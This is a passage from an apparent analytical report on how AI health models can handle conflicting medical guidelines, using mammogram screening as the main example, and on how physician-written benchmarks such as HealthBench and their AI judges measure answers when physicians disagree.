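|---|---|---|
| Rank the sources | Use the newest version of a body's advice | Outdated advice, or a factual dispute in which one panel used clearly better methods |
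| Match the user's country | Use the screening program where she lives | Jurisdictional |
| State only the common ground | Tell a 55-year-old that regular mammograms are worthwhile | Any type, if the shared advice answers the question |
| Present the positions with attribution | Name each body and give its main reason | Value-based, or factual and still unresolved |
| Ask for the deciding fact or preference | Ask how much a false alarm would bother her | Value-based or jurisdictional |
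| Take the safer action | Send someone with a possible stroke to the hospital | Factual, if one mistake is far worse than the other |
| Refer to a clinician | Send her to the doctor who manages her drugs | Any type, if the answer depends on an examination or on several illnesses at once |

### How each rule fails

Ranking works well between two versions of one body's advice, such as the American Cancer Society's old and new positions on PSA tests. Between different bodies, it fails whenever the top-ranked one is wrong, as a rule to follow CDC would have failed in early 2026. A ranking can also settle a question of values without anyone noticing. The American College of Physicians represents internists. In April, ACP (2026) recommended mammograms every two years from 50 to 74, and a discussion between doctor and patient for women in their 40s. Two radiology societies, the ACR and the Society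 of Breast Imaging, responded by asking ACP to defer to experts in diagnosing and treating breast cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*. Radiologists know more about mammograms than internists do, but that doesn't make them better judges of how many false alarms a woman should accept.

Choosing a guideline by the user's country doesn't work when guidance differs within that country. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's draft guideline, *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024), suggests no systematic screening for women in their 40s, but would offer a mammogram every two or three years to those who want one after hearing the benefits and harms. According to Gerrard's *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40* (2026), Manitoba will lower its eligibility age to 40 on December 31, 2026. A rule for Canadians therefore needs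 the user's province too. Even then, the model can only tell a user what she is entitled to. Elizabeth Glaseman, a breast cancer survivor who welcomed Manitoba's decision, warned that a lower age doesn't guarantee enough machines, staff or space.

A model can often answer using only what the guidelines agree on. If a 55-year-old American asks whether she should have mammograms, the model can say yes and leave out the disagreement over starting ages, which no longer affects her. This helps the 42-year-old less, because American bodies agree only that she may have a mammogram if she wants one, which she probably knew already. Giving only part of what everyone accepts can also mislead. For example, the radiologists' statement lists the USPSTF among the bodies that agree yearly mammograms from 40 save the most lives, but the USPSTF recommends mammograms every two years because it also weighs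 the harms.

Presenting the positions with attribution can make a weak position look as strong as a good one. It also leaves the choice to a user who may have asked because she couldn't choose.

Asking a question works when the user can supply the one fact or preference that would settle the matter. A woman knows where she lives and roughly how she feels about false alarms. She probably doesn't know whether she has dense breasts because, as the USPSTF points out, women generally find out after a mammogram. Questions can waste time in an emergency, and several in a row may make a user give up.

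Referring the user to a doctor makes sense when the user has both kidney disease and symptoms of low blood pressure. The Chinese SGLT2 guidelines give opposite advice for such a patient, so a doctor has to examine them and weigh one danger against the other. A referral doesn't help when a model uses it to avoid answering. The 42-year-old's doctor has the same conflicting guidelines and, judging by the 2016 survey of American doctors, may simply pass on the advice of whichever body that doctor trusts.

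### When is one choice safer?

The rule "take the safer action" works only if one mistake is much worse than the other. The illustrative table below compares two decisions for 1,000 people each, using the harm of one false alarm as the unit for all harm.

The numbers in the table are made up, except for the USPSTF's estimates. For a possible bleed in the brain, the made-up numbers are 20 deaths among the 1,000 people if they wait, and a trip to the emergency department counts as one false alarm. For mammograms, the USPSTF estimates that starting at 40 instead of 50 leads to 1.3 fewer deaths, about 500 more false alarms and two more overdiagnoses. Each overdiagnosis counts as 50 false alarms.

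| Decision | Harm from acting now | Harm from waiting, if a death equals 1,000 false alarms | Harm from waiting, if a death equals 300 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the emergency department | 1,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Start mammograms at 40 | 600 | 1,300 | 390 |

Going to the emergency department is safer however much a person values avoiding a death. With mammograms, starting is safer for a woman who considers a death as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and waiting is safer for a woman who considers it as bad as 300. The two choices are equally safe at about 460. A model that told both women to start now to be safe would be applying a value above 460 to both, instead of each woman's own.

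Developers can easily overlook the harm that a seemingly cautious choice can cause. Under the four-hour deadline for antibiotics, an early dose counted as the safe choice, although it could harm patients who turned out not to have a bacterial infection and could not help them.

### From a conflict to a rule

A developer could write rules for disputed questions in six steps:

1. Find the conflict and copy down each body's exact advice, including whom it covers.
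2. Classify the conflict as factual, value-based, jurisdictional, outdated or a mixture.
3. Check the certainty of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation.
4. Choose a kind of rule, or a combination.
5. Write the instruction with its exceptions, and a model answer to go with it.
6. Record the sources and their versions, the person responsible for the rule, and a date for reviewing it.

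A developer who writes the instruction first will tend to write down the advice they already know. Checking the strength of each recommendation before choosing the rule also prevents the common mistake of turning a conditional recommendation into an instruction to give everyone the same advice.

### Can software find the conflicts?

People can find well-known disputes by reading, but a large set of guidelines contains too many pairs of recommendations to compare by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (April 2026) describes a system that compares recommendations by combining language models with a logic solver.

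A language model first extracts recommendations about drugs and groups similar ones. It then translates each into a rule with a condition C and an action A, using standard medical codes and a fixed list of actions such as "recommend," "consider," "avoid" and "stop." One rule might be "if the patient has type 2 diabetes and kidney function below a certain level, avoid this drug." The solver, a program called Z3, looks for contradictions. Two rules contradict each other for at least one possible patient if:

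$$C_1 \wedge C_2 \ \text{is satisfiable, and}\ A_1 \ \text{conflicts with}\ A_2$$

The symbol ∧ means "and," and "satisfiable" means that some combination of age, diagnoses and test results would meet both conditions. The solver also checks whether the two conditions cover exactly the same patients, one group lies inside the other, or the groups overlap only partly.

For mammograms, the system would compare the USPSTF's advice for women aged 40 to 74 with ACP's for women aged 40 to 49, and find that the second group falls within the first. The USPSTF's action is "recommend" and ACP's is roughly "consider." These differ, but neither forbids what the other advises, so the system would label this a disagreement instead of a conflict. It wouldn't explain why the two bodies disagree, which a developer needs to know to choose a rule.

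The translation is the weak point. An expert checked 565 of the system's rules, and 80.1% matched the original text exactly. In more than half of the errors, the system had lost some context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" could become a rule that also applies to people without diabetes. Such a rule overlaps with more of the other rules, so it can produce false conflicts.

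Even with these errors, the system detected conflicts much better than language models working alone. Precision (P) is the share of reported conflicts that are real, and recall (R) is the share of real conflicts that the system reports. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The system had a precision of 0.826 and a recall of 0.898, for an F1 of 0.861. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.298. Its precision was 0.75, but it missed about four out of five conflicts.

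The test was biased in the system's favor because the researchers built it mostly from pairs of rules that their own software had produced, with labels corrected by experts. It couldn't include contradictions between recommendations that the software had failed to extract, so recall would probably be lower on a new set of guidelines. The other models also date from 2025. Still, at this precision, about 83 of every 100 alarms would be real conflicts, which is good for a first pass.

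### Can a model tell why sources conflict?

Google researchers Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the classification in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*. They collected 458 search questions, most of them not medical, and the web pages that Google returned for each. Annotators sorted the questions into five types, and the researchers matched each type to a style of answer.

| What the sources do | What the model should do |
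|---|---|
| Agree | Answer directly, without raising doubts |
| Give different answers that can all be correct | Combine them, without describing a debate |
| Hold opposing opinions or report opposing results | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Differ because some are out of date | Use the newest, and perhaps mention the older figures |
| Differ because some are wrong | Ignore the wrong ones |

When the researchers told a model the correct type of conflict, the share of answers in the right style rose by an average of 24 percentage points. The improvement was largest on contested questions. With an ordinary prompt, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 36.2% of these properly. When it failed, it often gave only one side or leaned heavily toward one. The share handled properly rose to 73.3% when the model had to name the type of conflict before answering, and to 87.9% when the researchers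 gave it the correct type.

Models are much less reliable at working out the type themselves. The best model in that study got 65.3% right. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 70.0%. Putting the same pages in a different order changed its classification on 9.4% of the questions, compared with 3.4% when the researchers reran it with nothing changed. When they planted one false page among pages that agreed, it correctly identified misinformation as the cause in about half of the cases. Splitting the decision into simple yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy for all 11 of the cheaper classifiers they tested.

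A wrong type label can cancel the benefit of giving the model a label. In the same study, giving the model a predicted type raised the share of answers that one AI judge rated suitable from 87.9% to 91.6%. A second judge's ratings showed no clear difference. Both judges' ratings improved when the model received the correct type.

People can assign each guideline conflict its correct type in advance. A search engine has to handle any question, but one medical field has a manageable number of important disputes. Bredehorst and colleagues found 80 clusters of inconsistent recommendations in heart disease prevention, and a few doctors could classify those within weeks. A model could suggest the labels, as long as someone checks them before they affect any answers.

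### A rule for the mammogram question

The positions of the USPSTF, the radiologists' societies and ACP are enough to show the range of American advice for the 42-year-old. Much of this conflict is about values. According to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*, ACP drew on the systematic reviews the USPSTF used, as well as Canadian and European ones, and kept its 2019 starting age. ACP and the USPSTF also disagree about facts, as ACP calls the benefit for women in their 40s uncertain, while the USPSTF relies on models to estimate it.

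None of these bodies has strong evidence for giving every woman in her 40s the same advice. The USPSTF has moderate certainty in its recommendation, and the Canadian draft recommendation is conditional, with very low certainty. The rule therefore should not tell the model to recommend one starting age to everyone. A better rule would have the model check for anything that puts the woman outside the guidelines, attribute each recommendation to the body that made it, and then ask about her preferences.

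An illustrative rule might read:

> This rule applies when a woman aged 40 to 49 in the United States asks when to start routine mammograms. Tell her that respected medical bodies support both starting now and waiting. Name at least one body on each side and give its main reason. Describe the benefits and harms as numbers of women. Ask how she feels about false alarms and whether her mother or a sister has had breast cancer, which would make starting now more worthwhile. If she asks for a recommendation, suggest a mammogram every two years starting now, say whose advice that is, and add that waiting is also reasonable. Do not use this rule if she has a lump or another symptom, has had breast cancer or a high-risk biopsy result, carries a gene mutation such as BRCA1, or had radiation to her chest when she was young. If she has a symptom, advise her to have it examined promptly. In the other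 cases, advise her to ask a doctor for an individual screening plan.

The exceptions come from the USPSTF and ACP, whose lists are nearly the same. The Canadian panel asks for benefits and harms in absolute numbers because relative ones can mislead. In its example, a treatment that lowers a risk from 2% to 1% cuts the risk in half but helps only one person in 100.

If the woman has mentioned only her age and that she lives in Chicago, a model answer could be:

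> You could reasonably start now or wait. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 because it expects the earlier start to prevent some deaths. The American College of Physicians recommends routine mammograms from 50 and a talk with your doctor before then, because in your 40s the harms may outweigh an uncertain benefit. If 1,000 women start at 40 instead of 50, about one more avoids dying of breast cancer, and about two more are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. Over ten years of mammograms every two years, more than a third of women have at least one false alarm, and about 7 in 100 have a biopsy that finds no cancer. The advice is different if you have a lump or another symptom, have had breast cancer or a high-risk biopsy result, carry a BRCA mutation, or had radiation to your chest when you were young. Do any of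 these apply, or has your mother or a sister had breast cancer? If not, how much would a false alarm bother you?

This answer leaves out the radiologists' advice to go every year because she first has to decide whether to start, and the interval matters only if she does. If she decides to start, the model should tell her that medical bodies disagree about the interval too.

The last step is to record what the rule depends on. An entry in the conflict registry could look like this:

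| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When should a woman at average risk start mammograms? |
| Type of conflict | Value-based and partly factual; jurisdictional for users outside the United States |
| Sources and versions | USPSTF, April 30, 2024, grade B; ACP, April 17, 2026; ACR and Society of Breast Imaging, 2026 reply to ACP; American Cancer Society, 2015 |
| Kind of rule | Attribution, then a question about preferences |
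| Owner | A named physician, with a deputy |
| Next review | June 2027, or as soon as a listed body changes its advice |

Someone has to watch the sources between scheduled reviews. Manitoba announced its new eligibility age four weeks before it takes effect, so a Canadian rule reviewed once a year could give women there the wrong information for most of a year. The Canadian draft also needs watching, because a model shouldn't present a proposal as settled national policy.

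### How does the model know that a rule applies?

A model can't apply a rule unless it recognizes the questions the rule covers. ARCagent, a system Chen introduced in September 2026, uses lists of trigger phrases to recognize disputed questions about ME/CFS. The four disputes in its conflict registry are about graded exercise, cognitive behavioral therapy, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease.

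The system draws on a library of 1,706 passages from 10 sources. For each question, it ranks the passages by a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{word match} + \text{topic} + \text{question type} + \text{conflict}$$

The first term measures how well the passage's words match the question. The topic term adds points if the passage covers the right subject, up to 5.0 for post-exertional malaise. The question-type term adds points if the passage suits the kind of clinical question. The conflict term adds 1.0 to a disputed passage when the user asks about the dispute and subtracts 2.0 when no trigger phrase matches. The model receives at most six passages, with no more than two from any source.

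Suppose a disputed passage scores 0.9 before the conflict term is applied and an undisputed one scores 0.4. If the question matches a trigger phrase, the disputed passage rises to 1.9 and ranks first. If it doesn't, the disputed passage falls to −1.1 and ranks second. With a few more undisputed passages in the library, it might then never reach the model.

Chen suppresses these passages by default so that the model doesn't bring up a controversy nobody asked about. This seems sensible for a question about sleep, and the registry raised no false alarms on unrelated questions in Chen's tests. But Chen also marks NICE's passages on graded exercise as disputed, including the warning against it. The trigger lists include everyday phrases such as "can I exercise with ME/CFS." If a patient instead asked how to get her strength back, her question might match none of them, and she might get an answer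 without the warning. A developer who copies this design should exempt safety warnings from suppression.

ARCagent scored 92.5% on questions about conflicts, compared with 90.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general models Chen tested. The registry may explain only part of this small lead. When Chen removed the passages from IQWiG, which represent one side of the main treatment dispute, ARCagent still scored 90.7%. With no guideline text in the library, it scored 88.5%, slightly above the 87.6% that its underlying model, Grok-4.20, scored on its own. Much of the score must therefore come from what the model already knew.

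A small AI judge produced these scores by checking the answers for key points. Across all types of questions, it gave ARCagent 95.3% and Grok-4.20 91.1%. Three medical graduate students rated 50 question-and-answer pairs without knowing which system had written the answers. They gave ARCagent 93.6% and Grok-4.20 94.1%, so ARCagent's advantage disappeared. Fifty pairs are too few to show that the registry doesn't help, but the students' ratings make the judge's scores hard to rely on.

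Chen's main example of the difference between the two systems also has a problem. When asked whether doctors still recommend graded exercise therapy, Grok-4.20 answered that it isn't recommended and that NICE explicitly advises against it. Chen quotes this answer but writes that Grok-4.20 treated the therapy as an established approach and missed NICE's position. ARCagent's answer does improve on Grok-4.20's by including IQWiG's different reading of the evidence, but that is a much smaller improvement than correcting dangerous advice.

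The registry's most useful feature may be its plain text format, which lets a clinician correct an entry when a guideline changes, without retraining the model.

### False balance, long answers and users who want a recommendation

Naming both sides can create false balance by presenting a weak position as if it were as well supported as a strong one. To avoid this, the registry should include a professional body's position only if its reasoning would survive something like the *Bolitho* test. The entry should also record where the evidence favors one side, as it does for the hepatitis B birth dose.

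The model also shouldn't repeat every claim a body makes for its position. The radiologists' societies warn that ACP's advice may lead to up to 10,000 more breast cancer deaths a year in the United States, nearly a quarter of the 43,170 deaths estimated for 2023. They also put overdiagnosis at 10% of breast cancers or less, while the trials that the USPSTF cites suggest 11% to 19%. The model can say that the radiologists recommend yearly mammograms from age 40 because they believe this prevents the most deaths, without adopting their figures. It should take its numbers from a systematic review or from modeling studies with published methods, and give a range if those differ.

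Teaching a model to look for conflicts can also make it report conflicts where there are none. In the tests by Cattan and colleagues, the share of suitable answers to questions on which the sources agreed fell from 78.4% to 74.7% when the model first had to name the type of conflict. It fell to 71.0% when the model named the type and answered in a single step. The drops are about 6 and 12 answers out of 161, so the smaller one could easily be due to chance. A registry should reduce the problem, because the model would raise a dispute only if a person had recorded one.

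Length is also a fair complaint, especially since training on rubrics already tends to make answers longer. But the two positions take up only 54 of the roughly 190 words in the model answer about mammograms. The rest gives the benefits, harms and exceptions, which the woman would need even if every medical body agreed. A developer who wants a shorter answer could have the model give exact figures only on request. The exceptions should stay, because without them a woman with a lump might read that she can wait and put off seeing a doctor.

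The hardest objection to answer is that many people ask a question because they want someone to tell them what to do. A woman who has just learned that experts disagree may feel worse off than before, and asking how she feels about false alarms may not help if she has never had one. The rule therefore lets her ask for a recommendation. The reply could be:

> I recommend starting now, with a mammogram every two years, as the Task Force advises. Most American insurers have to cover it. Waiting would also be reasonable if false alarms worry you more than a small extra risk of dying from breast cancer.

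This brings back a default, so the developer needs a reason for it. One could choose the USPSTF's advice because it is the national panel for preventive care, it recommends less frequent screening than the radiologists do, and its B grade means that cost is less likely to stop her. However, the Canadian panel reviewed research on what women want and concluded that most women in their 40s may not think the benefits outweigh the harms, although their views varied. A developer who found that review more convincing could make waiting the default and have the model name ACP as the source of the advice.

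## What do tests written by physicians measure when physicians disagree?

After writing a rule for a disputed question, a developer needs to test the model's answers. Many health tests rely on physicians to decide what a good answer contains. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Its only standard is physicians' judgment, so it can show whether a model answers the way physicians want, but not which of two medical opinions is right.

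### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Its 5,000 conversations imitate patients and clinicians talking to a model. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some are synthetic, that others came from people trying to make models fail, and that OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty.

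Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: an answer earns 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections," and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is calculated like the reward for the invented mammogram rubric, except that penalties reduce the points earned and the total available includes only positive points.

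Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a public version of the test, illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman who needs insulin but is afraid of needles. Answer A below is from the guide. Answer B, added for this report, ignores her fear and makes up a test result.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells her how to monitor her safety | 7 | 7 | 7 |
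| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tells her to ask her doctor about the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **22/22 = 100%** | **8/22 = 36%** |

In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context (16%), communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). A correct answer can therefore score badly because it is short. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries averaged 283 words and earned 54.2% of the accuracy points but only 21.6% of the completeness points.

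Physicians who wrote their own answers without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's best models of April 2025 scored 49%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's caution that doctors don't normally answer questions in this style. But style doesn't fully explain the gap, because in a comparison OpenAI published in June 2026, a separate panel of physicians also rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model, above those of physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. The models are better at writing this kind of answer, but the 13% score is a poor measure of how much medicine the physicians know.

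### Criteria that contradict each other

A rubric can be inconsistent even when physicians wrote all of it. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports an example that clinicians found while reviewing a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. A 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two criteria worth 7 points each reward listing other checks, including mammograms and blood pressure, and giving general lifestyle advice. Four other criteria penalize straying from the question, so a model could both gain and lose points for the same sentence about mammograms.

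The reviewers flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems came from the original criteria. Some were duplicates or unfinished text. Others were medically doubtful, such as awarding 5 points for naming low calcium, magnesium or potassium as a cause of leg cramps.

HealthBench Consensus, a more carefully checked part of HealthBench, uses 34 general criteria across 3,671 conversations. A criterion applies to a conversation only if most of the physicians consulted agreed that it was relevant there. They did not vote on whether any particular answer met it. Most of HealthBench's criteria are outside this part. Of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used, 35,028 had been written for a single conversation.

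In a chart from OpenAI, the "thinking" version of GPT-5 scores 95.7% on HealthBench Consensus and 67.2% on the full test. Later models therefore have little room to improve on the criteria physicians agreed on, and differences between their overall scores will depend mostly on the criteria that fewer physicians have checked.

### Checking the AI judge

HealthBench's AI judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. It receives an answer and one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. To test the judge, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, which covered 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion.

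The comparison uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met," so a judge that marked everything as met would score badly. GPT-4.1, the judge, scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 cases, the judge agreed with physicians slightly more (0.707) than physicians agreed with one another (0.681).

All of these cases used the 34 consensus criteria, so the check doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 applies criteria written for a single conversation. A criterion about the starting age for mammograms would be one of these.

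The result also depends on which physicians the AI judges are compared with. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared three AI judges with a group of 90 physicians, mostly residents (doctors still in specialist training), and a group of 45 more senior physicians. All three judges agreed more closely with the first group. A developer who adjusts a judge to match the physicians who are easiest to recruit may unintentionally adopt junior doctors' standards.

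Changing the judge can also greatly change the scores. Inspect Evals reran parts of the test on 250 conversations with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge. On the hardest conversations, the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, rose from 2% to 20.5%. On the consensus criteria, the error rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 8% to 20%. Very low scores rose and very high ones fell, as would happen if the smaller judge made more random mistakes. The smaller sample may explain some of the change.

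### Where the disagreement comes from

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed all 60,896 judgments and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would have produced agreement in about 65% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore a little under 0.4. OpenAI's clinicians agreed about as often as these physicians when they judged mental health replies.

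Variance measures how much a set of marks differs from its average, and a variance decomposition divides it among possible sources. If one physician marks 90% of criteria as met and another marks 60% on similar answers, some of the variance comes from who is marking. Some also comes from which criterion is being marked if, for example, nearly every answer uses plain language but few ask for missing details. The residual is the variance that neither source explains.

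| Source | Share of variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything specific to the single case |

Strict and lenient graders are not the main cause of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

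The 81.8% of variance includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers. For example, an answer that sends a stroke patient to the hospital should get a different mark from one that doesn't. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of each share. If two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, disagreement accounts for half of that, 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. By this estimate, nearly 60 of the 82 points come from physicians marking the same answer differently, and a little over 20 come from differences between answers that physicians would agree on.

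Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for predictors of the disagreements. They compared 26 medical specialties and found no significant difference in any of the 300 pairs. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that call for a value judgment, but the wording and length they tested explained only 1.2% of the variation. A model that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance, so developers probably can't use a similar model to identify contested cases in advance. Physicians also seemed to agree no better within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases assigned to them.

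### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The one predictor that stood out was the kind of uncertainty a question involved. Physicians had labeled some of the questions this way in a separate exercise, and Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases.

| Kind of question | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
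| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without. When context is missing, the odds are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, which is about two and a half times the odds of 0.15 for questions with no uncertainty.

Missing context probably causes disagreement because each physician fills the gap differently. If the 42-year-old asks only whether she needs a mammogram, one physician may picture a woman at average risk, while another wants the model to ask about her mother's health. If OpenAI added the missing details to all its test questions, the test couldn't show whether a model asks for details that real patients leave out. Disagreement would also fall only modestly, since these labels explain just 3.4% of the variation in it.

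The result for medical uncertainty is more surprising. Borgohain and Mariathas take it as evidence that inherent clinical ambiguity isn't the main cause of disagreement. That may be true of the criteria they studied, but it doesn't mean physicians agree on disputed treatments. The average disagreement rate across the three groups in the table is 19.2%, the same rate the paper gives for HealthBench's questions about hedging (expressing a suitable amount of doubt), so the physicians were probably judging how an answer handled uncertainty, not which treatment it recommended.

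A doctor who would start mammograms at 40 and one who would wait until 50 can both approve of an answer that admits the evidence is uncertain. They would be much more likely to disagree about the criterion "advises a mammogram every two years, starting now." The labels may also have excluded some disputes, because physicians had to agree that a question was uncertain before it got the label. A question that some physicians consider settled might not have qualified.

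This is still encouraging for developers. If physicians can agree on how a model should discuss a dispute, they can grade its answers against a rule that tells it to present both positions, even if they would give the patient different advice.

### Two graders per case

In 94.1% of the cases, exactly two physicians marked the answer. When the two disagree, there is no majority, and nobody knows which one most of their colleagues would support.

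Two graders can also miss a dispute. If physicians are evenly divided on a question, two chosen at random will agree half the time, and the question will look settled. If physicians are split 80 to 20, the two will disagree in 32% of cases, and in 4% both will hold the minority view, which will look like the consensus. The 22.5% disagreement rate therefore understates how many of these cases divide physicians.

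No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show whether disagreements reflect lasting differences of opinion or slips of attention. Slips could matter a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding in breast tissue, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. To distinguish the two causes, OpenAI would need more physicians per case and would have to show some of them the same answer again weeks later.

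### The same agreement, very different accuracy

Kaul and Khurshid examined the 5,105 cases in which the criterion required an answer with no factual errors. Two physicians and GPT-4.1 marked each case.

| Physicians | GPT-4.1 found no errors | GPT-4.1 found errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both found no errors | 3,175 | 221 |
| Disagreed | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both found errors | 246 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 and both physicians gave the same verdict in 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. If those verdicts were all correct and GPT-4.1 was wrong in every other case, its accuracy would be 66.2% and the physicians' marks would be about 88% accurate. If GPT-4.1 was right every time, the physicians' marks would be about 79% accurate. Both scenarios produce the same table, so a reader can't tell from the agreement figures which one is true.

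Neither extreme is likely. A more reasonable assumption is that two physicians who agree are usually right. If they always were, GPT-4.1's accuracy would be between 66.2% and 90.9%, depending on how often it was right in the 1,258 cases where the physicians disagreed. That range is still too wide to show whether the judge is good enough to train a medical model.

In the table, both physicians found an error in 451 answers, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of them, or 55%. The physicians may have been wrong about some, but two separate objections are a good reason to check an answer again. A developer who trained a model with GPT-4.1 as the judge could be rewarding many answers that physicians would reject as false.

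### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a second test, HealthBench Professional, along with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical professionals. The test covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and scored them at several levels, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. The test is much smaller than HealthBench, with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. It has about two criteria per conversation, compared with a median of 12 in the part of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used, so a single questionable criterion can decide much of a conversation's score.

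The extra review should remove some careless mistakes, but clinicians' views are still the only standard. Kaul and Khurshid wanted to know where those views came from, so they used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to search guidelines and similar documents for a passage supporting each criterion. They checked the results by hand.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
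| The document doesn't address it | 67 |
| The document contradicts it | 28 |
| The document reports a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| Not about clinical facts or decisions | 150 |

Of the 985 criteria left after excluding 150 nonclinical ones, 881 (89%) had support. Allowing for an error rate of up to 3%, Kaul and Khurshid put the figure at about 86%. They contrast this with studies in which only 55% to 60% of real care followed guidelines, and suggest that physicians who grade in the abstract may defer to documents instead of drawing on their full experience.

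That could be right, but the two percentages measure different things. Real care also falls short of guidelines because patients refuse treatment, clinics run out of time and doctors forget. A criterion that a physician writes from experience could match a guideline, since both may reflect the same trials.

The 86% also doesn't show that the criteria are neutral. A criterion that rewards starting mammograms at 40 would count as grounded because the USPSTF's guideline supports it, but so would one that rewards waiting until 50, which ACP's guideline supports. The 37 criteria in the rows for contradiction and lack of evidence or consensus are a better place to look for hidden disputes, and a few physicians could review them in a day or two.

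### What physicians can judge and guidelines can't

*GAPS* (2025) is one of several proposals to derive criteria from guidelines instead of opinion. It objects that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to the strength of medical evidence, and that nobody explains why one criterion is worth more than another. These complaints are fair for criteria on drugs and tests, but much of what makes an answer good isn't in any guideline.

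A diabetes guideline can specify when to start insulin, but it probably won't cover how to reply to a woman who is frightened of needles, whether to ask her a question before answering, or how much detail she can use. More than a quarter of HealthBench's criteria cover context, communication and following instructions. Even Kaul and Khurshid, who want tests to rely more on patient outcomes, accept that people are the final judges of empathy, social norms and ethics.

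Another reason to involve physicians is that they can judge urgency. Guidelines usually start from a known condition, but a chatbot user may report only a headache and a stiff neck. A physician who has seen many such patients can judge whether the chatbot's answer would get this user to the hospital soon enough.

Physicians judge some of these qualities more consistently than others. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care physicians with two AI systems in simulated consultations. In ten scenarios, two actors each played the patient, and the resulting rankings agreed well on history taking and red flags, the signs of a possible emergency, but poorly on how clearly the doctor explained things and how well the doctor addressed the patient's concerns. In HealthBench, however, physicians disagreed in 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals,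 slightly more than average. Physicians may agree on obvious emergencies but disagree about how urgent milder cases are.

The case for using physician-written criteria to judge communication is therefore weaker than it first appears. Physicians know what a patient needs to hear but may not be the best judges of whether she understood it. To test understanding, a developer could show the answer to women in their 40s and ask them to explain in their own words what they would gain and risk by starting mammograms now.

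## Does tying the criteria to published guidelines solve the problem?

Linking each criterion to a guideline solves part of the problem. Anyone can then check where a criterion came from, and the developer can find the criteria that need revising when a guideline changes. But somebody still has to choose the guideline. For the 42-year-old who asks about mammograms, the answer that scores well now depends on which panel the rubric cites rather than which physician wrote it.

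### How a linked criterion would work

Less than three months after HealthBench came out, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) proposed tying test criteria to published guidelines in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*. They argue that a test built on expert opinion can preserve regional habits and individual doctors' quirks. They expect the most trouble in poorer countries, because local guidelines there may differ from the ones HealthBench's physicians had in mind and the test has few questions about neglected tropical diseases.

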